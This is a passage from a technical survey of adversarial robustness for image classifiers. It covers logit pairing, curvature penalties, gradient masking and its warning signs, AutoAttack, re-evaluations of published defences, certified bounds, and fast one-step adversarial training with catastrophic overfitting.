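Kannan and colleagues also proposed two penalties that take much less computation and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing pushes the logits of two randomly chosen training images closer together, even if the images belong to different classes. Logit squeezing keeps all logits small. Both worked best with Gaussian noise added to the images. On MNIST, logit squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD, not far below the 93.2% from PGD training.

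The largest claim was for ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. Kannan and colleagues tested each network against a suite of one-step and multi-step attacks, each aimed at a particular wrong class and using at most ten steps, and reported the worst result. Top-1 accuracy was 1.5% for the one-step-trained network of 2016, 3.9% for a network trained on a mixture of clean and PGD examples, and 27.9% for one trained with adversarial logit pairing.

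Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the images to the attacker's chosen class. An attack that accepted any wrong class reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss around some images was bumpier than on an undefended network and lower close to the image. The attack therefore needed more steps to succeed.

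This does not refute the 27.9% figure for the exact network that produced it. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own figures came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, add that the attacked network's classification loss used only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with PGD training.

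Mosbach and colleagues tested that combination and the penalties that take little compute. They searched for the most damaging PGD step size and number of steps. The default attack took 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, from a single start. The strongest took 200 steps from 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 400 steps from 100 random starts on CIFAR-10. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual size.

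| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Half clean, half PGD | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half clean, half PGD, with adversarial pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| PGD only | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| PGD only, with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

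The penalties that take little compute gave almost no protection. For some MNIST images, PGD reached a loss high enough to guarantee an adversarial example from only a few of the 10,000 starting points, whereas Mądry and colleagues had seen tightly grouped losses. Training with these penalties involves no attack, so a network can develop masked gradients without having adapted to a weak attack. A penalty on the logits lowers the loss surface near the images or makes it more uneven, without necessarily improving the worst case.

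The evidence for adversarial pairing is less clear. It helped slightly when half of the training images were clean, but when all of them were PGD examples, it lowered accuracy under the strongest attack. Each figure was measured on 1,000 test images, so the 1.7-point gain on MNIST amounts to 17 images. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the strongest attack cut the accuracy of another released network from 31.8% to 3.6%. When networks were trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet with PGD, pairing raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains were true robustness or more masking.

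### Penalties on curvature: CURE and LLR

Since masking often involves a sharply curved loss, another option is to penalise the curvature directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did so with curvature regularisation, or CURE:

L(x) + c · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is the gradient's sign vector scaled to length one, h is a small distance and c is the weight of the penalty. CURE moves the image in the same direction as FGSM but compares the gradients at the original and moved images instead of the losses. A low loss at the moved image therefore does not remove the penalty if the gradient has changed.

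CURE measures curvature along only one direction, so the choice of direction matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the gradient with the direction of greatest curvature, using a measure that is 1 for parallel directions and about 0.02 for random directions in the input space. The measure averaged 0.43 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Curvature in other directions can still go unpenalised. On the bent network from the earlier example, the FGSM direction leads away from the bend and the gradient is constant along that direction, so the CURE penalty is zero.

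Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks with CURE for 20 passes through the data, using two gradient computations per update. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 41.4% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. For a smaller network the figures were 36.3% and 43.7%. The wide network's accuracy was still 41.1% under 100 steps, and an attack that does not use the network's gradient did no better, so there was little sign of gradient masking. CURE therefore needs little computation and improves robustness, but by less than PGD training does. Gradient alignment, a later remedy for failures in one-step training, also compares gradients at nearby points.

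Qin and colleagues instead looked for the place in the box where the linear approximation is worst. Their local linearity regularisation, or LLR, uses the measure

γ = max | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |, over all δ in the box

and trains on

L(x) + λγ + μ |g·δ*|

where g is the gradient at the clean image, δ* is the perturbation at which the gap is largest, and λ and μ are weights. The reason for having two penalties is the inequality

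|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ

which holds for every δ in the box. If the predicted change and the gap are both small, the loss can hardly change anywhere.

The FGSM-regularised loss controls only the sum of the predicted rise ε‖g‖₁ and the remainder R, so a large negative remainder can offset the contribution of a steep gradient. Both penalties in LLR are absolute values, so they cannot cancel. γ is 1.89 on the bent network and zero on the straight one. The LLR objective is still looser than the inequality, because it penalises g·δ only at δ*, where the predicted change may be smaller than elsewhere in the box. The multi-step search for δ* starts from a random point and can fail.

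This search needs fewer steps than PGD training does. With two steps, LLR using only the γ penalty gave a CIFAR-10 network 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while two-step PGD training gave 0.0%. With a single step, LLR reached only 1.6%, so the better penalty still needed a search of more than one step. In a comparison using one wide network design and longer searches, LLR scored 52.81%, TRADES 50.53% and PGD training 49.79%.

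Qin and colleagues also found that LLR networks lost about two points under a stronger attack, while PGD-trained networks lost almost six. They suggest that ordinary PGD training may leave some masking behind.

On ImageNet at 4/255, two-step LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under attack and 30-step PGD training reached 39.7%, measured on the first 1,000 test images. LLR training took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for PGD. At 16/255, the budget used in the logit pairing claim, every method Qin and colleagues tested scored below 8% against attacks that could succeed by causing any wrong classification. They doubt that this budget is a fair test. In one photograph of a bobsled, the attack had removed the curbs of the track and drawn faint objects on the white background, so the perturbation was no longer imperceptible.

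### Multi-step training in 2026

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the rise in the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% six years later. Better objectives such as TRADES account for part of this rise, and more data and larger networks account for much of the rest. Some pairs of entries in Croce and colleagues' table illustrate the effects of data and network size. One method scored 56.17% without extra data and 60.04% with it, even though the second network was slightly shallower. Another method, which used extra data throughout, rose from 62.76% to 65.87% with a much larger network.

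The TRADES penalty needs no labels, which makes extra data easier to use. Researchers can compute it on unlabelled photographs or on synthetic images from a generative model, with another network supplying labels for the ordinary loss.

More computation alone brings diminishing returns. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best methods exactly, because small changes to the training set-up could affect the results. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extends such estimates to include the quality of generated training images, and predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. In a small human study, the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of the perturbed images. If that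 estimate is right, part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark, because some perturbations within the budget change what an image shows.

Robustness still reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found in 2026 that robust CIFAR-10 networks were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

For networks of ordinary size, the gap between multi-step and one-step training has become small. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for its own method, which takes little compute. Only one method in its comparison scored higher, a form of PGD training that takes several times as much compute.

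## 2018 onwards: testing whether measured robustness is real

Logit pairing seemed robust until other researchers ran PGD for more steps. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common such overestimates of robustness were. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that all claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. New attacks that stayed within each defence's stated limits defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

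| Defence | Dataset | Method | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Turns each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Switches off units at random | 0% |
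| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Changes the image's size and position at random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Replaces the image with the output of a generative model | 55% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | Trains on multi-step examples | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Trains on one-step examples and on examples from an earlier network | 15% |

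The last two rows show the defences that did not obfuscate their gradients, both of which are forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. The 15% is for a budget of 0.015, about half that of the other CIFAR-10 rows with a per-pixel limit, but Na and colleagues had claimed only 16% in their own tests with a strong attack.

Some of the other defences also recommended adversarial training, which the table leaves out. The new attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from a claimed 80% to 30%, well below that of PGD training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

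### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the design of a defence. The one-step-trained ImageNet network had an ordinary design, and its gradient became misleading during training. A tester can usually find the component that causes designed masking and work around it, but learned masking has no such component.

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000, and a slight change in brightness normally leaves all ten digits unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues left the encoding in place but computed the gradient as if each step were a smooth ramp. Gradients can also shatter by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on voting data that were often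 so confident that they output exactly one for one class and zero for the other. The limited precision of computer arithmetic then made their gradients zero.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. Attackers can get around this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. Stochastic activation pruning, one such defence, had originally been tested only with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each of many steps reduced its accuracy to 0%.

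Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in succession. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all these runs, and the product can shrink towards zero or become enormous. For this reason, the PixelDefend paper had dismissed attacks that backpropagate through the whole defence as impractical, and it claimed 46% accuracy. Since PixelDefend changes an image only slightly, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if it changed nothing. This approximation was accurate enough for their attack to reduce accuracy to 9%.

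### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest masked gradients. None of them should occur if the white-box attack finds the adversarial examples that exist.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack can search the same box more thoroughly, so it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- A transfer attack, or another attack that does not use the target's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack. An attacker who has the weights can run every attack available to one who does not.
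- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. If 100,000 random points in the box include an adversarial example, a search guided by a useful gradient should find one too.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate. The larger box contains the smaller one, along with all its adversarial examples.
- An attack with no budget does not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

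*Measuring the False Sense of Security* found two of these signs in adversarial interpolation, a published CIFAR-10 defence. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, while the same doubling lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained network with extra training data from 59.0% to 33.0%. The defence also still had 4.0% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the perturbation size. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 39.0%.

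### Applying the signs to FGSM training

The same paper tested networks trained only on FGSM examples, with no clean term in the loss (α = 0). Adding a clean term would not rule out masking, because the clean loss is also low at a degenerate minimum. The gradient-free attack in the table estimates the slope from the loss at nearby points.

| Attack | FGSM training, 16/255 | FGSM training, 8/255 | PGD training, 8/255 |
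|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 77.0% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 88.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| Gradient-free, 8/255 | 1.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% |
| PGD, no budget | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Whether the network trained at 16/255 shows the warning signs depends on the white-box attack. With FGSM it shows two of them: a larger budget raises its accuracy from 77.0% to 88.5%, and the gradient-free attack does far more damage than FGSM. With PGD it shows none of the four signs that can be checked from the table, and the paper did not test random search. PGD does more damage than FGSM and the gradient-free attack, and it always succeeds when its budget is unlimited. Accuracy under PGD is already zero, so a larger budget cannot lower it. Because this network has no robustness at all,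 the signs detect an inadequate attack rather than a vulnerable network.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* adds a sixth sign, a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and under stronger ones, which does single out this network. The paper also proposes measures that require less computation than AutoAttack. One is the similarity between one-step and multi-step directions, which Tramèr and colleagues had also used. At 8/255, it was 0.07 for the network trained with FGSM at 16/255 and 0.72 for the PGD-trained network. But an undefended network scored 0.06, so a low value shows only that a single gradient poorly predicts the direction a multi-step attack takes.

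The FGSM-trained network in the middle column shows none of the signs tested. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.5 points below the PGD-trained network's, a difference of about three images if the test used 200, as the rounding suggests. But another network, given one-step training with the same budget, ended with 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack

The result of a PGD test depends on the step size, the loss and the number of steps, all of which the inventors of a defence used to choose for themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices by fixing a suite of four attacks, called AutoAttack:

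- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
- APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
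- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores.

The second loss is necessary because cross-entropy can mask gradients by itself. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every predicted label unchanged but pushes the probabilities to almost exactly zero or one, where the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein therefore devised the difference of logits ratio:

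−(z_y − highest score of any wrong class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the true class. Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. (The version aimed at a chosen class has a slightly different denominator.) One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the new loss. For another, the two figures were 89.48% and 0.00%.

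AutoAttack includes Square Attack because the other three attacks all use gradients and may fail together. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, the better version of APGD left accuracy at 32.34%, and Square Attack left it at 20.44%. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, which gave an accuracy of 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% the defence's inventors had reported.

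Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was the LLR network, at 52.84% compared with the reported 52.81%, but its inventors had used an attack with 180 restarts that took far more computation. CURE fell only from 41.4% to 38.5%, so its modest robustness was mostly real. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

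### Defences that passed a standard test

Some researchers began to treat the absence of the five warning signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provided a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. It showed none of the signs in its inventors' own tests.

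Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Adding noise to the weights raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. The network still had some robustness from its adversarial training, but the noise had only made adversarial examples harder to find. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist and acknowledge that this may not catch every case.

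The checklist remains in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence does not mask gradients, partly because accuracy falls as the attack's budget and number of steps increase. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) similarly considers inflated results unlikely because its evaluation uses AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, an attack that does not need gradients.

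In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found that a network can learn to mask its gradient even when the training attack takes many steps. They placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only this front end, on PGD examples, at a very low learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The combined network was differentiable throughout and contained nothing meant to hide its gradient. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the classifier, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% under 50-step PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but only 1% under Square Attack. They also found that a defence that makes random choices can defeat Square Attack too.

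They then combined three such networks and picked one at random for each prediction. Accuracy under Square Attack was now 74%, presumably because the scores the attack compares before and after a change may come from different networks. The front end barely alters an image, so an attacker who knows the design can ignore it and compute the gradient of the classifier alone. This is an adaptive attack, one built for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

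| Classifiers in the random ensemble | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 70% | 3% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 74% | 1% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The ensemble with 90.8% under AutoAttack kept some real robustness from its adversarially trained classifiers, while ensembles of ordinary classifiers had almost none. The warning signs would have helped here, because the accuracy of the networks with a front end fell unusually slowly as the perturbation budget grew and stayed above zero even when every pixel could take any value. AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences, but that version leaves out Square Attack. RobustBench does not accept randomised defences.

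"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, shows a similar gap. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them from several layers of a network and combines the predictions with a special ranking rule. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255:

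| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a version that takes a plain average of the predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |
| Best result for each image from this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% |

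Replacing the ranking rule made the largest difference in the first stages, so the rule was a major source of the masking. None of the techniques was new. The defence's inventors had also pointed out that perturbations computed on the network resembled the target class, a trait that many robust networks share. The result shows that a network can have this trait and still have very little robustness.

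Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also tested the original attack. They replaced the network's final layer with one built so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack again. It found one for only 60% of inputs, so it missed adversarial examples that existed for the other 40%.

A faulty attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of the same re-evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found it. The corrected PGD attack saves its adversarial images to disk, and a separate program then tests them on the original defence.

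### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes concern diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so testers often approximated it. For DiffPure, the best-known method of this kind, *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists an accuracy of 81.40% on CIFAR-10 under an attack with approximate gradients. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% under an attack with the full gradient, averaged over the noise, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate estimate of 46.84%. The settings were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the attack with approximate gradients missed many adversarial examples.

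Wesego and Rooshenas propose a purifier whose measured accuracy also depends on how the attack computes the gradient. One version was 88.27% accurate when PGD used a one-step approximation and 71.09% accurate when AutoAttack differentiated through the full procedure, though the second test covered only 128 images. They also report that the accuracy of two earlier purifiers fell to 0% under a 2025 attack called DiffBreak. That attack makes smooth changes outside the usual per-pixel budget, so this result is not comparable with the figures above.

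In *Keep It Real* (2025), a defence that compresses images before classification did well against attacks that used its gradient but collapsed under some that did not, which is one of the five warning signs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES sometimes masks gradients, much as logit pairing did. Talluri's review of robustness testing, *Auto-ART* (2026), notes that whether this happens depends on settings such as the batch size, the learning rate and the weight β. A good AutoAttack result for one TRADES network therefore does not show that every run is free of masking.

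Most defences have never been independently tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They selected 211 papers that described defences and had public code, but could run the code from only 46. They asked AI agents to break these 46 defences, and the best agent broke 21% of them. Those results are from early 2025, and models have advanced considerably since then.

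### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, there may still be an adversarial example that it did not find. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which further attacks can lower but not raise.

A tester should therefore combine attacks image by image, counting an image as correctly classified only if it withstands all of them. Suppose that two attacks each fool a network on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but only 40% under both. Even a large combination can be beaten by a better attack. Talluri cites one from another team that lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defences.

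Athalye and colleagues ask for an adaptive attack on every new defence, and for another whenever the defence changes. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computation, because a network is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

Certified bounds give a lower limit on a model's true robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the box changes the label of a given image. One way to get a certificate is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take over the whole box, and check that the true class always has the highest score. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so a failed proof does not mean an adversarial example exists.

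The lower bound on robust accuracy from certification and the upper bound from attacks can be close. The most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, at a budget of 0.3, had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. At most 64 of the 10,000 test images were therefore neither certified nor successfully attacked. The network's inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% under their own attack, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

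Such bounds usually require a network trained to make the proofs easy. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that these networks could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large. Randomised smoothing works with larger networks, but it classifies many noisy copies of each image, often about 1,000, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

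The standard form of smoothing also limits the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so changing every feature by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. A certificate for a length of 0.5, a common Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, covers a per-pixel budget of only about 2.3/255. Proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

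## 2020 to 2022: random starts revive one-step training, and it collapses

By 2020 the usual way to train a robust network was PGD training, which takes several times as much computation as one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, reported that one-step training works just as well if each attack starts from a random point in the box. Others soon found that this holds only for moderate budgets and short training runs. With larger budgets or longer runs, the network abruptly loses its robustness partway through training.

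### One gradient step from a random start

The idea came from "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method that uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats each batch several times and carries the last perturbation over to the next batch. Its steps are as large as FGSM's, yet the trained networks withstand PGD. Wong and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation made for one batch of images makes little sense as a starting point for another, so the benefit probably comes from starting at some point other than the clean image.

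Their method treats each image as follows:

1. Draw a perturbation δ, with every feature uniformly random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Clip every feature of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss at x + δ.

Here α is the step size, as in PGD, and they recommend setting it to 1.25ε. The loss has no clean term, so all the weight is on the perturbed copy. Each image takes as much computation as in plain FGSM training.

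They also borrowed two techniques from a competition for fast ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls to zero over a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic. The table gives their results for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They tested the network against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
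|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image (FGSM) | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
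| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The best one-step result was 46.06%, while PGD training with the fast schedule reached 50.69%. One-step training with a random start was therefore about 4.6 points less robust, but it cut the training time by more than 80%. The claim that the two methods are equally good compares the one-step result with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for PGD training without the fast schedule.

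A PGD test alone might have missed gradient masking, so Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks and checked them with the exact solver that Tjeng and colleagues had used. At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images robust for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.3, the budget used in training, the exact check took too long. Accuracy under PGD at that budget was 88.77% for the one-step network and 89.90% for the PGD-trained one. On ImageNet at 2/255, one-step training reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD in 12 hours on four GPUs, and free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

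The network trained on plain FGSM examples and stopped early is an exception to the usual claim that FGSM training protects only against FGSM. It was trained without random starts or multi-step attacks, but it classified 38.86% of the images correctly under strong PGD. The claim does hold for the full run with the same training attack, which ended at 0.00%. Stopping early reduced clean accuracy by 14 points, perhaps partly because the learning rate had not yet fallen to the small values normally used at the end of training.

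### Catastrophic overfitting

During one-step training, accuracy under a multi-step attack can suddenly fall to near zero while accuracy under the training attack stays high. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the training attack, so its robust accuracy collapses even on the training images, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. Wong and colleagues suggested that catastrophic overfitting may be why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

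Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the first 22 or so epochs (passes through the training data), FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, with the average loss under PGD at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only that number would have thought the network had improved.

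*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracked the same kind of collapse batch by batch. Nearly all of the fall in robustness happened within 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before it, the similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD declined from 0.79 to 0.32, a warning that is easy to miss with one measurement per epoch. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse. Images with the smallest clean margins tended to lose their robustness first.

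Early stopping requires a check that can detect the collapse. After each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy dropped sharply. A weaker attack can miss the collapse. In the batch-by-batch study, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

Training can still collapse with a random start. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained 25 networks from different random seeds, using a random start and a conventional 100-epoch schedule, and all 25 collapsed by epoch 70. The 30-epoch schedule that Wong and colleagues used ends before most collapses at 8/255.

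Li and colleagues also found collapses in runs that seemed successful. When they tested one such network every ten batches, its robust accuracy fell suddenly and recovered within a few batches, too quickly for once-per-epoch tests to detect. They concluded that random starts help mainly by letting training recover, because some starting points still lead to damaging perturbations, and training on these restores robustness. To test this, they removed the random start and switched to ten-step PGD for a few batches whenever validation accuracy fell. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and remained robust. Adding the random start back made collapses much rarer, so random starts seem to help prevent collapses as well as helping the network recover.

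### Why the 2017 random start had failed

R+FGSM, the 2017 attack, also began with a random move, but it started at a random corner of a box half the size, and its gradient step was only half the budget. Wong and colleagues tested these two differences separately on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, training ten networks for each combination.

| Random start, per feature | Gradient step | Robust accuracy, mean and standard deviation |
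|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.15 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The uniform start made the larger difference, and a full step helped only when combined with it. With the 2017 settings, the results varied so much that some networks must have been fairly robust and others hardly robust at all. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues had reported for R+FGSM training is well within this range.

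Wong and colleagues thought the new start worked because it made the training examples more diverse. Plain FGSM changes each feature by exactly ε, up or down. R+FGSM at half the budget changes each feature by −ε, 0 or ε. A step of 2ε from anywhere in the box also ends at −ε or ε after clipping, which would explain why the step of 16/255 failed. A network trained on such examples might learn to resist only perturbations with those values. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations of a collapsed network had more features strictly between 0 and the limit than those of a robust network.

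This was only a hypothesis, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) still regarded the success of the random start as unexplained.

### The argument from shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the diversity hypothesis by removing diversity from PGD training. After ten PGD steps, they moved every feature to −ε or ε, so the network trained only on corners of the box, as in FGSM training. Its accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners is harmless if the attack finds damaging ones.

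They proposed instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Each feature may still change by up to ε, but many change by less, which reduces the perturbation's Euclidean length. To calculate the effect, suppose that the gradient is positive for some feature. The feature starts at a random value between −ε and ε, moves up by α, and stops at ε if it would go beyond that. The average of its squared final value is

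ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

and a negative gradient gives the same result. Their lemma states that the average length of the whole perturbation is at most √n times the square root of this expression, where n is the number of features. In simulations with many features, the average was close to this limit.

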